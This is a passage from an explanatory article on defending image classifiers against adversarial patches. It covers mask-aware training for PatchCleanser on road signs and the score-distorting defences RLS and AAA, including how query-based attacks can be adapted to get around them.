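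How the developer trains the network can matter as much as the choice of defence. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests PatchCleanser with two networks on a road-sign dataset, using patches that cover 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of pictures for one network and 4.8% for the other, because the networks often misclassified masked signs. Training on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

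In the same experiments, the first network was 80.9% accurate under real patches after the new training. Its accuracy against the best possible patch therefore lies between 53.5% and 80.9%. The upper limit could probably come down, because the test patches targeted the undefended network and a search against the defended one might find more effective patches.

### Distorting the scores

Some defences leave the network as it is and alter the scores it returns. Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, draws a random number m for each query and multiplies every class score by it:

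z′ = m · z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b

Because m is positive, the order of the classes and the accuracy don't change, but the attacker can no longer compare losses from different queries.

In the earlier example with the cat picture, patch A lowered the margin loss from 1.5 to 0.3. If the defence draws m = 0.6 for the original picture and m = 8 for patch A, the attacker sees losses of 0.9 and 2.4 and rejects a patch that helped. The opposite error, in which a small m makes a patch look much better than it is, does more lasting damage because random search compares every later proposal with that false value and rejects nearly all of them.

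Dashtbani and colleagues tested RLS on ResNet-50 with m between 0.5 and 1,000. On ImageNet, success rates fell from 100% to 48.5% for Square Attack and to 37.3% for an attack that changes 100 scattered pixels. The researchers didn't test a patch attack, but Patch-RS uses the same acceptance rule as Square Attack, so RLS would probably lower its success rate too. The drop might be larger for Patch-RS because the successful Square Attacks took only 14 queries on average, so most must have worked almost immediately, and a small patch rarely succeeds that fast.

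An attacker who knows about the defence can query each proposal several times and average the scores. On a CIFAR-10 network, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 36.3% with one query per proposal to 42.5% with ten and 73.2% with 100. The protection is therefore far from complete, but at 100 queries per proposal, a patch attacker with a budget of 10,000 queries could test only 100 proposals.

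An attacker may be able to get around RLS with far fewer queries. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled scores themselves, all multiplied by the same m. If the attacker divides the margin by the gap between the highest score and the average score, m cancels out. In the cat example, this gives 1.0 for the original picture and 0.39 for patch A, whatever m is, so one query per proposal is enough. If the model returned probabilities, the attacker could do the same with their logarithms, unless m was so large that the small probabilities were rounded to zero. The tests with averaging don't show how well RLS would hold up against this method.

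AAA, short for Adversarial Attack on Attackers, distorts the scores without randomness. It makes the loss rise and fall like a wave as the attacker gets closer to success, so a search that accepts only lower losses gets stuck in a dip. After ten failed proposals in a row, Dashtbani and colleagues' adapted attack searches for higher losses instead, until it gets stuck again. This change nearly doubled the success rate but raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

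RLS also gives honest users less reliable confidence values. Because it never changes the predicted label, any patch that fools the original network also fools the protected one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that RLS does little against label-only attacks. An attacker with a copy of the network could also make the patch on that copy, without seeing the distorted scores. A developer who wants to know how vulnerable the network is should therefore switch off the distortion before running Patch-RS.
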